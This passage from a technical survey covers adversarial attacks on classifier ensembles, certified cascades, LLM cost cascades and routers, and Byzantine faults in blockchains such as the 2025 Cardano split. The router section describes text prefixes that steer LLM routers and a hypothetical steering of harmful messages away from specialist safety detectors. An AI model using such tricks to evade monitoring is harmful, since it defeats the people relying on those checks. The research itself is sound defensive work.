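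Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 pictures in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020). They summed the logits of three networks, each trained by a different method to resist adversarial examples, and attacked the sum with changes of up to 8/255. The ensemble labelled 51.9% of the altered pictures correctly, while its members labelled 65.5%, 66.8% and 48.8% of them correctly. Most of the pictures fooled just one member, whose logits pulled the sum towards the wrong label. The ensemble did worse than its best member, which scored 54.86% when attacked alone.

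When the same three networks decided by majority vote, accuracy under attack was 57.4%. This comparison depends on how good the attacks were, because a vote is harder to attack in practice. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input number would affect the output. A vote count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until some member changes its label. Devvrit and colleagues therefore designed new attacks for voting, including one in which each step targets the least confident member among those still right. Voting had a smaller advantage when the members were about equally robust. The best such ensemble reached 59.17% by voting and 57.9% by adding logits.

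### Cascades that stop at the first certificate

Some classifiers can attach a certificate to their output, which proves that no input within a stated distance of the original would get a different label. It doesn't prove that the label is correct. Certified classifiers tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, so researchers have tried to combine several. One popular way is a cascade, which runs its members in a fixed order, returns the first label that comes with a certificate, and presents that member's certificate as its own. If no member certifies its label, the cascade returns the last member's label.

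This looks safe, because every certificate that the cascade passes on is true. But Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the cascade's certificate can still be false, using a counterexample with two models. A version with numbers in place of pictures makes it easy to check. Suppose each certificate covers a distance of 1. The first model answers "go" for every number below 2 and "stop" otherwise. The second answers "stop" for every number above 0 and "go" otherwise. The correct answer for 1.5 is "stop", and an attacker changes the input from 1.5 to 0.8:

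| | Input 1.5 | Input 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | go, no certificate | go, certificate |
| Second model | stop, certificate | stop, no certificate |
| Cascade | stop, certificate | go, certificate |

At 1.5, the first model is too close to its boundary at 2 to have a certificate, so the cascade uses the second model. At 0.8, the first model is far enough from its boundary, so the cascade uses its answer. A change of 0.7 therefore reversed the cascade's decision, even though the cascade had certified that no change of up to 1 could alter it.

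Neither model changed its answer, and every individual certificate is true. This has to happen in any such counterexample. The first model's certificate at the new input also covers the original input, so the model must give the same label at both. The second model's certificate at the original input covers the new one in the same way. The attack only moves the certificate from one model to the other. A certificate guarantees that a model's label stays the same nearby, but not that the model will still have a certificate there, and the cascade uses certificates to choose which model's label to output.

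The first model was wrong about the original input before anyone attacked it. The attack is strict if the models' task is to issue only true certificates. If their task is to label every input correctly, the first model has failed, though not because of the attack.

### Attacking real cascades

Mangal and colleagues designed the cascade attack to find such inputs. It first lists the members that disagree with the cascade's decision on the original picture. For each one, it searches within the certified distance for a picture on which that member has a certificate and no earlier member does. The listed member cannot change its label during this search, for the reason given above. Earlier members may change theirs, but they don't have to.

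The last member is an exception, because the cascade uses its label even without a certificate. If its label for the original picture matched the cascade's, the attack has to change that label. If the two labels already differed, removing all the other members' certificates is enough. The published success rates combine all these cases, so they don't show how many attacks left every member's label unchanged.

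Computing certificates at each step is slow, so the attack instead raises the target's score for its own label and pushes the earlier members' scores closer together. A member with nearly equal scores is close to its boundary and unlikely to have a certificate. In one test, this cut the time for 32 pictures from more than four minutes to about four seconds and made the attack only slightly less effective.

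The researchers tested cascades of two to seven networks that another team had trained and published. Some classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and others classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives four of the fifteen cascades, with the largest change allowed to any one number in the picture:

| Cascade | Claimed: certified and correct | Attack succeeded on this share of those | Correct under attack | Best single member: certified and correct |
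|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.1 | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, limit 0.3 | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% | 56.21% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% | 16.04% |

The best member of the first cascade could alone certify the correct label for over 95% of the digits, but after five more members were added, the cascade was right about 11% of them under attack. The attack was much less successful on CIFAR-10, where it broke between 3% and 18% of the certified decisions. Mangal and colleagues write that cascades almost always do worse under attack than their best member's certified accuracy, but in their results this is true of only seven of the fifteen cascades, all of them on MNIST. Still, a single false certificate is enough to disprove a cascade's guarantee.

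The way the networks were trained probably made the attack easier. Each later member learned only from pictures that the earlier ones could not certify, so it may be wrong, sometimes confidently, about pictures that an earlier member handles well. For those pictures, the attacker only has to remove the earlier member's certificate.

### A vote that keeps certificates true

As a remedy, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. Each member has a fixed weight, and the label with the most weight wins, whether or not its supporters have certificates. The ensemble issues a certificate for the winning label $j$ only if, for every other label $k$,

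$$\text{certified weight for } j > \text{all uncertified weight} + \text{certified weight for } k$$

Suppose an attacker changes the input by no more than the certified distance. Members with certificates cannot change their labels. In the worst case, every member without one switches to the same rival $k$. The inequality ensures that $j$ still wins, so the ensemble's certificate is true whenever its members' certificates are. The paper's term for a rule with this property is "soundness-preserving".

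With five equal members, three certified votes for "stop", one certified vote for "go" and one uncertified vote are enough for a certificate, because 3 is greater than 1 + 1. In the two-model example, the ensemble gets no certificate at 1.5, because the one certified vote doesn't outweigh the uncertified one. Unlike a cascade, the weighted vote chooses the label without using certificates, so moving a certificate from one member to another cannot change the decision.

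In principle, this rule can also improve on its members. Suppose three models are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 pictures, with exactly two of them certified and correct on each of 75 pictures. An equal vote is then certified and correct on those 75. But in the experiments, the vote never beat the best single member's certified accuracy. With the networks from the published cascades, an equal vote did very badly because the members were good at different pictures and rarely supported the same correct answer. When a program learned the best weights, it usually gave one member more than 99% of the weight. Three networks trained separately on all the data were instead so similar that combining them added almost nothing.

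### Cascades that save money

Providers of AI models also use cascades to reduce costs. A cheap model answers first, and an expensive model takes over if the cheap one's confidence is below a threshold. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer questions about pictures. They computed a patterned frame, 16 pixels wide, that makes the cheap model less confident without pushing it towards any particular wrong answer. The same frame works on new pictures. They needed access to the cheap model's logits, or those of a similar model, but didn't need to know how the cascade measured confidence.

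On one set of questions, the attack lowered the average probability that a cheap model gave to its chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04, and nearly all attacked questions went to the expensive model. On another set, the cascade's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 89.7%. The final answer is therefore usually right, but the cascade chooses the wrong model to give it, and the user gets better answers than the provider intended to pay for.

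Routers have the same weakness. A router chooses a model before any model has answered, based on how difficult the question looks. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found short strings of text that, placed before almost any question, made routers send it to the expensive model. The strings worked on several commercial routers and did not make the answers worse. Telling the router to treat the question as complex did not work well.

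Shafran and colleagues raise a more dangerous possibility, which they did not test. If a system detects harmful content by using a router to send it to models that each specialise in one kind of harm, an attacker might steer a message away from the specialist that would have caught it. This would be a strict group attack on the specialists, since the right one would never receive the message, but the attacker would have to fool the router.

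### Choosing a member at random

Another type of ensemble picks one member at random for each input and returns its label. An attacker doesn't know which member to target, and the ensemble needs only as much computation as one member. If the members' task is to label the input correctly, strict attacks on the ensemble are impossible, because it is wrong only when the chosen member is wrong.

Randomness is less useful if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the ensemble picks one of two members with equal probability, an input that fools only one of them succeeds half the time. An attacker who can submit it five times has a 97% chance of at least one success if the ensemble picks a member afresh each time.

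Such an ensemble can also seem more robust than it is if it is tested only with the obvious attack, which follows the average of the members' gradients. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) showed that this attack can be arbitrarily ineffective. Suppose an attacker can move an input by 1 unit. One classifier changes its label if the input moves 0.8 units north, and the other if it moves 0.8 units east. The average gradient points north-east. Moving 1 unit in that direction takes the input only about 0.71 units north and 0.71 units east, so it fools neither classifier. Moving 1 unit north fools the first classifier and succeeds half the time.

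In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) built an attack that avoids this mistake. It takes the members in turn, starting with the one the ensemble is most likely to choose, and finds the shortest way across each member's decision boundary. It then shifts the perturbation in that direction, unless this would make the ensemble more accurate. They tried it on a well-known defence that combined two networks. Under the averaged attack, the defence had labelled 61.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 45.7% for a single robust network. Under the new attack, its accuracy was 40.7%, so the single network was the better choice.

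Another test used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87% of the time on pictures designed to fool one of the others. Yet when the ensemble chose among them at random, the new attack cut its accuracy to 14.88%. If each altered picture had fooled only one member, the ensemble would still have been right two-thirds of the time, so the altered pictures must often have fooled two or three members at once.

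In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing between two members helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each member. Let $r$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation. Randomising beats using the better member alone if and only if

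$$r > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best policy is then to choose each member half the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r)$. If the attacker can fool each member on 50% of inputs, the success rate falls to 40% when $r$ is 20%, and to 25% when $r$ is 50%, the highest value possible in this case. The defence with two networks failed this test because the attacker could fool the second network on every input, which made the difference between the members too large. A high $r$ is also hard to achieve, because adversarial examples for one network often work on others.

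*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who change their data to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants might. A random choice between two classifiers can beat any fixed one, especially when people can game either classifier but not both.

### Ensemble defences that later attacks broke

Other defences failed as randomised ensembles had. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined three defences that each combined several weaker ones, including two whose parts had been chosen to work well together. An attacker who knew how each defence worked could beat it with small perturbations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences, at least three of them ensembles. Most of the thirteen had already been tested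 against attacks tailored to them, but those tests were too weak.

Adding members has not solved the problem. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) studied a defence made of 72 networks, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. Some transformations, such as rotating or flipping a picture, are reversible, so an attacker can compute a perturbation for the transformed picture and undo the transformation. When the ensemble used only reversible transformations, attacking a single well-chosen member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to about 33%. Irreversible transformations, such as compression, raised this to about 50%, whether the ensemble voted or averaged. Using more networks made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the transformations.

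A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", treats several layers of one network as members. It combines their scores with CrossMax, a rule designed to prevent one confident member from dominating. CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores. It then subtracts each label's highest score across members from all of that label's scores. The third-highest result becomes the label's final score, so one or two extreme scores cannot raise a label on their own.

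Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence seemed robust mostly because it was hard to test. CrossMax and the random noise in the defence made the gradient nearly useless, so standard attacks missed many adversarial examples. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that simpler ensemble and used them to attack the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise. With some further improvements, their attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These figures come from a corrected version of the test, because the first version had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large.

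These defeats show that a high score against a standard attack is weak evidence of robustness, though they don't make ensembles useless. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives testers a more encouraging example. Random ensembles of varied networks resisted a common gradient attack, but AutoAttack, a widely used package of several attacks, reduced their accuracy to slightly below the average of their members.

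### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during its training, is still the most reliable way to make a classifier robust in practice. Combining such networks in an ensemble can help further. *MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts the confidence of an accurate network and a robust one before mixing them. The mixture correctly labels 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.71% under attack. The adjustment hardly changes either network's own accuracy, so defenders, like attackers, can change a group's decisions by changing its members' confidence.

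The amount of computation ensembles use is a serious objection to them. Dbouk and Shanbhag noted in 2023 that one of the best robust ensembles used about four times as much computation as a single network of the same design, and that a larger single network could match it using the same amount. Their own method for training randomised ensembles reached similar robustness with much less computation. So the strongest case for ensembles may be that they need little computation if the provider runs only one member at a time.

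Recent work certifies the whole ensemble at once, which avoids the cascade's mistake. It often uses randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label is common enough, a small change to the input cannot displace it. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a guarantee for majority-vote classifiers that add noise to their networks' weights as well as to the input.

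Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train each member with a different amount of noise and combine the members' scores in one of two ways. One is an average that gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. The other is the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the members' scores. A few extreme members have little effect on the median, and with two labels and an odd number of members it always agrees with the majority, so in the three-scanner example it would still report the file as harmful. The method achieved higher certified accuracy on average than the ensembles it was tested against, especially for larger perturbations, where the accuracy of earlier ensembles falls steeply.

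Even so, these guarantees cover only small changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that certified distances are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. For a standard smoothed classifier, the certified distance is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the probability of the most common label and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is 0.58. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it 1.74, three times as far. To certify that distance at the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75, though each number only runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier would still have to recognise the picture 99% of the time.

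## Inputs that different members read differently

A vote makes sense only if everyone votes on the same thing. Members who receive the same input can still read it differently, and an attacker who finds an input that causes this can divide a group that would otherwise agree. Engineers first met the problem in computers that control machinery such as aircraft, where the usual cause is a failing part, and attackers have since used it on blockchains.

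### A signal between 0 and 1

Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 as voltages. In one common family of chips, a receiver must read anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1. The specification doesn't define a reading for voltages in between, because a working sender's output passes through that range only briefly. If a failing sender holds the line at 1.4 volts, one receiver may read 0 and another 1, and both still meet their specification.

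Timing can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a message counts only if it arrives within 10 milliseconds. If it arrives almost exactly at the deadline, a computer with a slightly slow clock will accept it, and one with a slightly fast clock will discard it.

A Byzantine fault is one that looks different to different observers. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) illustrated such faults with failures observed in real systems, because misconceptions about them were still common, even about whether they occur.

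A signal halfway between on and off can defeat a three-way vote. Suppose computers A, B and C read the same on/off sensor and each sends a command to a motor, which follows the majority. If one computer's command differs from the other two, the system treats that computer as broken and disconnects it.

1. The sensor starts to fail and sends 1.4 volts. A and B read 1, and C reads 0.
2. The motor obeys A and B, and the system disconnects C.
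3. The sensor sends 1.4 volts again. This time A reads 1 and B reads 0.
4. The vote is tied, and no third computer is left to break the tie.

All three computers work, and the only faulty part is the sensor, which has no vote. The system can survive the loss of any one computer, but a single bad sensor has stopped it. Someone who controlled the sensor or its wire could do this on purpose. That would be a strict group attack, because every computer does what its specification requires.

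When the inputs are numbers rather than on/off signals, the vote can fail at once. *IGOR*, by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, describes computers that read three sensors and use the middle value. Two sensors report 5 and 7. The third is faulty, and one computer reads it as 3 while the others read it as 8. The first computer therefore uses 5 and the others use 7. If a third computer had read the faulty sensor as 6, it would have used 6, and no two of the three would have agreed.

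### The Byzantine generals problem

The name "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send different messages to different people. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

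- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In a computer system, the commander is the sensor or other source of the input, and the lieutenants are the computers that use it.

With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so must still attack. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

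Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, and each then follows the majority of the three reports. If the commander is the traitor and sends three arbitrary orders, all three lieutenants have the same list of orders and so make the same choice. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and only one false one.

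A group needs at least $3f + 1$ generals to cope with $f$ traitors. Lamport and colleagues derived this from the three-general case. If $3f$ generals could cope with $f$ traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating $f$ of them, which is impossible. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower the bound.

Signed messages lower the number of computers required, because a lieutenant who holds two conflicting orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is the traitor. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby (1995), in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication*, give the requirement as $f + 2$ computers. They also found that ordinary digital signatures are not enough by themselves. For example, a faulty computer can save a correctly signed message and resend it later, which makes the original sender look faulty.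 The lower requirement applies only if messages arrive within a known time. Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin (2024), in *Beyond the Whitepaper*, note that without such a limit, no group can tolerate more than $f$ faulty members out of $3f + 1$. Most blockchains that decide by rounds of voting use this ratio.

### Agreeing on the input first

Majority voting hides a broken computer only if all the working ones produce the same output, which requires them to use the same input. Connecting every computer to the same wire does not guarantee this, because they can read a halfway signal differently. Lamport and colleagues point out that readings can differ even when the source is working correctly. If two computers read a clock as it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new time.

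The computers therefore have to compare readings before they act. In the motor example, A, B and C would each report their reading to the other two. All three would then have the list 1, 1, 0, use the majority value of 1 and send the same command, so the system would not disconnect C. In the example with three sensors, the computers would agree that the faulty sensor's reading was 8, and all of them would use 7.

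Members can agree on an input that is wrong. Gong and colleagues distinguish a symmetric fault, where a component sends the same wrong value to everyone, from an arbitrary fault, where it may send different values to different receivers. Agreement reduces a sensor's arbitrary fault to a symmetric one at worst. To catch the wrong value, the system also needs other sensors to compare it with.

Agreement also takes time, because coping with $f$ faulty computers requires at least $f + 1$ rounds of messages. Loveless and colleagues write that a single round can take several milliseconds in aircraft and spacecraft. Agreement can take as long as the calculation that follows it, or longer. Their system saves time by starting a separate calculation for each sensor's value while the computers are still deciding which value to use. This cut the delay by a factor of up to 1.75, but it needs processors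 with several cores.

### How one transaction split Cardano

Byzantine agreement ensures that members receive the same data, but they can still interpret it differently. This happened on the Cardano blockchain.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Nodes collect transactions into blocks, and each new block extends a chain of earlier ones. Every node checks each block and refuses to build on one that breaks the rules. On Cardano, a lottery decides who adds the next block, and an operator's chance of winning depends on its stake, the amount of ada (Cardano's currency) that holders have assigned to it. When chains compete, a node follows the longest one it considers valid. The nodes are the members of this group, and the blocks they add are their votes.

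On 20 November 2025, a malformed transaction split Cardano's test network. At about 08:00 UTC the next day, someone sent a similar transaction to the main network. It was a request to place stake with an operator identified by a hash, a fingerprint of fixed length, but this hash was twice the correct length. Lanningham's *Poison Piggy* illustrates the error with the operator's short name, as if the transaction had named "RATSRATS" instead of RATS, the personal pool of Cardano's founder, Charles Hoskinson.

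Three recent releases of the node software (10.3.1, 10.4.1 and 10.5.1) cut the hash down to the right length and accepted the transaction. Older versions rejected it, as the rules require. The *Incident report* (2025) from Intersect, which coordinates Cardano's development, traces the bug to 2022 but says nothing used the faulty code until about a year before the split. The older versions also ran many wallets and the websites where people look up transactions.

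So the network split. According to *Ouroboros*, published by Cardano's developer, IOG, operators with a supermajority of the stake ran the faulty versions. Their chain, nicknamed the "pig" chain, grew faster at first. The minority built a "chicken" chain without the bad transaction.

The developers had to choose which chain to support. The pig chain would have won sooner, since it had most of the stake. But they had already announced a fix that rejected the transaction, and accepting the transaction instead would have disrupted wallets and exchanges for much longer. They asked operators to install the fix and join the chicken chain.

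Recovery was much easier because the faulty nodes accepted everything that the correct nodes accepted, plus the oversized hash. They therefore considered the chicken chain valid and would switch to it as soon as it became longer than the pig chain, while the correct nodes would never have switched to the pig chain, however long it became.

But the chicken chain had a deadline for catching up, because a Cardano node will not undo a block once 2,160 more blocks have followed it, which normally takes about 12 hours. For several hours, Lanningham's forecasts showed the bad transaction reaching that depth first. In that case, operators would have had to repair every node on the pig chain by hand. The split itself delayed the deadline, because each chain had only part of the stake and so grew more slowly than usual. The forecast improved as more operators upgraded, and at about 22:17 UTC, a little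 over 14 hours after the split began, the chicken chain became longer and the remaining nodes switched to it.

The longest gap between blocks on the surviving chain was 964 seconds. Test transactions, which normally took about 20 seconds to enter the ledger, sometimes took more than seven minutes. Exchanges stopped deposits and withdrawals, and Coinbase kept them closed for about 14 hours.

Most transactions reached both chains, but 479 appeared only on the pig chain and so disappeared when it lost. They made up about 3.3% of the total, which is 14,401 in Lanningham's shorter account, *Cardano's 14-Hour Stress Test* (2025), and 14,383 by the counts in the longer one. IOG tried to resubmit all 479, but none was still valid. For 23, the only problem was an expired time limit. The other 456 depended on funds that someone had already spent or that did not exist on the surviving chain.

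Intersect's *Cardano mainnet incident* states that nobody stole any funds. Lanningham wrote that theft seemed unlikely but that analysis was continuing. Most of the detailed accounts come from people and organisations that depend on Cardano's reputation, though the accounts agree on the main facts.

### Fooled nodes and disputed intent

The nodes that accepted the transaction were running the software their operators had chosen, and nobody had taken control of them. But that software broke Cardano's rules on this input, so in this report's terms the nodes were fooled and the attack was not strict.

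A strict version of this attack would need a specification that allows two readings. JSON, a common text format for data, comes close because its standard recommends, but doesn't require, that each name appear only once in a record. A payment request might contain the name "amount" twice, first with the value 10 and then with 1,000. If the program that approves payments uses the first value and the program that makes them uses the last, the group pays out 1,000 after approving 10, without either program breaking the standard.

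People disagree about why someone sent the transaction to Cardano's main network. The Block's *Hoskinson involves FBI after developer's 'careless' experiment splits Cardano blockchain* (2025) reports that a developer using a pseudonym apologised and called it a careless attempt to reproduce the transaction from the test network. The developer also denied having sold ada beforehand or bet on a fall in its price, according to BeInCrypto. Hoskinson called it a "premeditated attack". Intersect described the transaction as "explicitly crafted" to trigger the bug and treated the incident as potentially malicious.

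Some reports blamed artificial intelligence. The developer had admitted relying on an AI system's instructions for blocking traffic in and out of a server, but Lanningham thinks AI played no part in building the transaction itself.

### Bitcoin in 2013 and Ethereum in 2021

Bitcoin accidentally split in a similar way in March 2013. Andresen (2013) explains in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that someone produced a valid block that drew on a larger number of earlier payments than any previous block. Version 0.8 of the software accepted the block, but many older nodes rejected it because it needed more locks than their database allowed at once. This limit had in practice become one of Bitcoin's rules, though nobody had intended it to.

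The new version's chain had about 60% of the network's computing power, which plays the role of stake in Bitcoin. The developers nevertheless chose the old chain, as one of them explained on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist in *Warning* (2013). Two large groups of miners, the operators who produce blocks, went back to version 0.7, even though this cost them a lot of money. The old chain then overtook the new one, and nodes running version 0.8 switched to it. The split lasted about six hours, or 24 blocks, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013). During that time, somebody spent the same coins twice, apparently just to see whether it would work.

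The August 2021 split on Ethereum was an attack. go-ethereum's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021) comes from the team behind Geth, one of several programs for running an Ethereum node. A researcher had told the team about a bug in how Geth copied data. Suppose memory contains 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a transaction copies the first four numbers one place to the right. Geth was also supposed to keep the original four numbers, but it stored them in the same memory, so the copy changed them from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 0, 1, 2. A transaction that used those numbers would then give different results on faulty and correct nodes.

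The go-ethereum team published a fix on 24 August. Three days later, someone exploited the bug using money from a service that hides where funds come from. Most miners stayed on the correct chain. The team later called its decision to announce the fix in advance "dangerous". GCVE's *Consensus flaw during block processing in go-ethereum* (2021), an entry in a public register of security flaws, classifies the bug as an "interpretation conflict".

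| | Cardano, 2025 | Bitcoin, 2013 | Ethereum, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes that made the error | newer versions, which accepted an invalid transaction | older versions, which rejected a valid block | unpatched Geth nodes, which computed a wrong result |
| Nodes with most of the weight at first | those in error | those not in error | those not in error |
| Chain that survived | the correct nodes' chain | the faulty nodes' chain | the correct nodes' chain |

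Bitcoin settled on the chain that its faulty nodes accepted, because those nodes were stricter. Version 0.8 could accept either chain, but many older nodes could accept only one. Members that have to reunite without changing their software can do so only on a chain they all accept.

### A wrong decision and no single decision

An ambiguous input can lead the group to decide wrongly, or lead its members to reach different decisions and each act as if theirs were the group's. Blockchain engineers call the guarantee that the ledger never splits "safety" and the guarantee that it keeps making progress "liveness."

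Cardano suffered both kinds of harm, but the wrong decision was fairly harmless in itself. If every node had truncated the long hash, some ada would at worst have gone to the wrong operator's pool, though tools that could not read the transaction would have failed. Most of the danger came from the disagreement between nodes. Lanningham gives the example of an exchange that follows the losing chain. A customer deposits ada there, trades it for another currency and withdraws the proceeds. When the losing chain disappears, the exchange loses the deposit, but the customer keeps the other currency.

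The kind of harm depends partly on the aggregation rule. Under a longest-chain rule like Cardano's, a bug that affects less than half of the stake causes only a short split if the faulty nodes also accept the correct chain. If it affects more than half, the split lasts until enough operators upgrade. On many other blockchains, members vote on each block, and a block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the votes approve it. A bug that affects more than two-thirds of the votes can make an invalid block final. If it affects fewer, the invalid block fails, but the group stops if each side rejects what the other accepts and neither has two-thirds.

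IOG argues that Cardano fared better than a blockchain that finalizes blocks by vote would have. With more than two-thirds of the votes on the faulty side, the bad block would have become final, and the developers would have had to add an exception to the node software and to every wallet and bridge that relied on that software. The argument is sound as far as recovery is concerned, but users of a longest-chain system have to accept that recent transactions may disappear.

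The $3f + 1$ bound does not prevent this kind of failure, because it assumes that no more than $f$ members are faulty. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not yet seen a verifiable case of more than $f$ members colluding to attack such a system. But members with the same bug don't have to collude, because one input makes them all faulty at once, even though the attacker controls none of them.

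### Identical members fail together, different members can split

One defence against a shared bug is to have several teams write the software independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on the 1999 paper of that name by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, says the aim is to keep any one error from affecting more than a third of the members. It adds that this is difficult and doesn't always work, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places, as experiments with independently written programs have confirmed.

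Ethereum follows this approach. When the Geth team tested the 2021 bug on three other programs, none of them had it. CryptoSlate's *FBI called as Cardano split in two by a single transaction* describes how a bug in a program called Nethermind made the nodes running it fall behind in early 2024 while the rest of Ethereum carried on. But how many members use each program matters more than the number of programs. With four equally popular programs, a bug in one affects 25% of the members, which is below a third. If one program has 70% of the members and three others have 10% each, a bug in the popular one can still make an invalid block final. Geth has often run on more than half of the nodes that process Ethereum's transactions.

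Solana, another blockchain, long relied on essentially a single program. A bug in that program tends to stop the whole network rather than split its members, as it did for about five hours in February 2024.

Every additional program also gives an attacker more disagreements to look for. Four programs make six pairs, and a difference between any two of them may be enough to cause a split. Diversity therefore makes a split easier to cause, but it makes a wrong decision harder to cause because that requires an error that most of the members share. Lanningham expects the same trade-off as new programs for running Cardano nodes appear, and thinks splits between independently written programs are less likely to resolve on their own. Each program may accept something that the other rejects, so neither side can simply switch to the other.

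Running the same program on every member would not rule out splits. Cardano's nodes split even though they all ran versions of one program. Andresen found that Bitcoin could have split even if every node had run version 0.7.2, because the number of locks a block needed depended on how each node had arranged its data on disk. A large network also cannot upgrade every node at once, so old and new versions will usually run side by side for a time.

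Which risk matters more depends on what the group can do when its members disagree. An exchange can stop withdrawals for a few hours, so it has good reason to run different programs and treat disagreement as a warning. A flight computer can't wait, so it needs a rule that always produces one command, and its designers have to make sure the rule gives every member the same answer.

### Strict input checking

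The simplest way to handle an ambiguous input is to reject it. If every Cardano node had checked that the hash was exactly the right length, they would all have rejected the transaction and the network would not have split.

After its own split, Bitcoin adopted a temporary rule of this kind. Andresen's *Fixes for 0.8.1 release* (2013) describes a version that accepted only blocks the older software could also handle, with a limit of 4,500 on the number of different transactions a block could touch. If $S_i$ is the set of inputs that version $i$ accepts, the aim is to accept only inputs in

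$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_k$$

that is, inputs that all $k$ versions accept. This gave operators a few months to upgrade the old nodes. In August 2013, the network accepted a block that nodes without the changes could not process, and left them behind.

A stricter rule can itself cause a split if only some members adopt it. On a longest-chain network, the rest will follow once the stricter members have most of the weight, but until then the stricter members may be alone on a shorter chain. The rule also has to be exact. Bitcoin's accidental limit was strict, but it was dangerous because it varied from node to node.

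Rules for digital data can be exact, because a hash either has 28 bytes or it doesn't. Voltages and arrival times vary continuously, so receivers can disagree about a signal near a boundary. If engineers design receivers to reject any signal between 0.8 and 2 volts, a signal at almost exactly 0.8 volts may look like a valid 0 to one receiver and an invalid signal to another. Moving the boundary only changes the voltage at which this happens, so the members still have to compare their readings.

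Alternatively, one program can read the input and pass its interpretation to all the members. They then cannot disagree about the meaning, but a mistake in that program will mislead all of them. Cardano had a small version of this problem. Most of the websites that display its ledger relied on the same component, and when it failed on the test network, the developers could not see what was happening until they found another way to follow the chain.

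### Differential testing

Testers can use differential testing to look for ambiguous inputs before attackers do. They give the same inputs to several programs, or several versions of one program, and investigate whenever the results differ. They don't need to know the right answer, because a difference means that at least one program is wrong or the specification is unclear. CryptoSlate recommends differential testing as the more fundamental remedy for splits like Cardano's.

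A tester could have exposed the Cardano bug by taking a valid transaction, making one of its hashes too long and sending it to an old and a new version of the node. One would have rejected it and the other accepted it. Random bytes would probably have missed the bug because they almost never form a transaction that reaches the faulty code. Tests built with Cardano's usual tools would also have missed it, because those tools did not produce oversized hashes. Lanningham supports generating test inputs from the specification, which defines how long a hash should be and so gives testers a reason to try other lengths.

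Testing the most extreme case is not enough either. Bitcoin's developers had successfully processed blocks of the maximum size on their test network, so nobody suspected that a smaller block could need more locks. Andresen proposed programs that would send large numbers of random transactions to the test network. This might have found the problem, but a test on a few computers could still have missed it if their data happened to be arranged favourably on disk. Comparing members' programs also cannot reveal a mistake that they all share.

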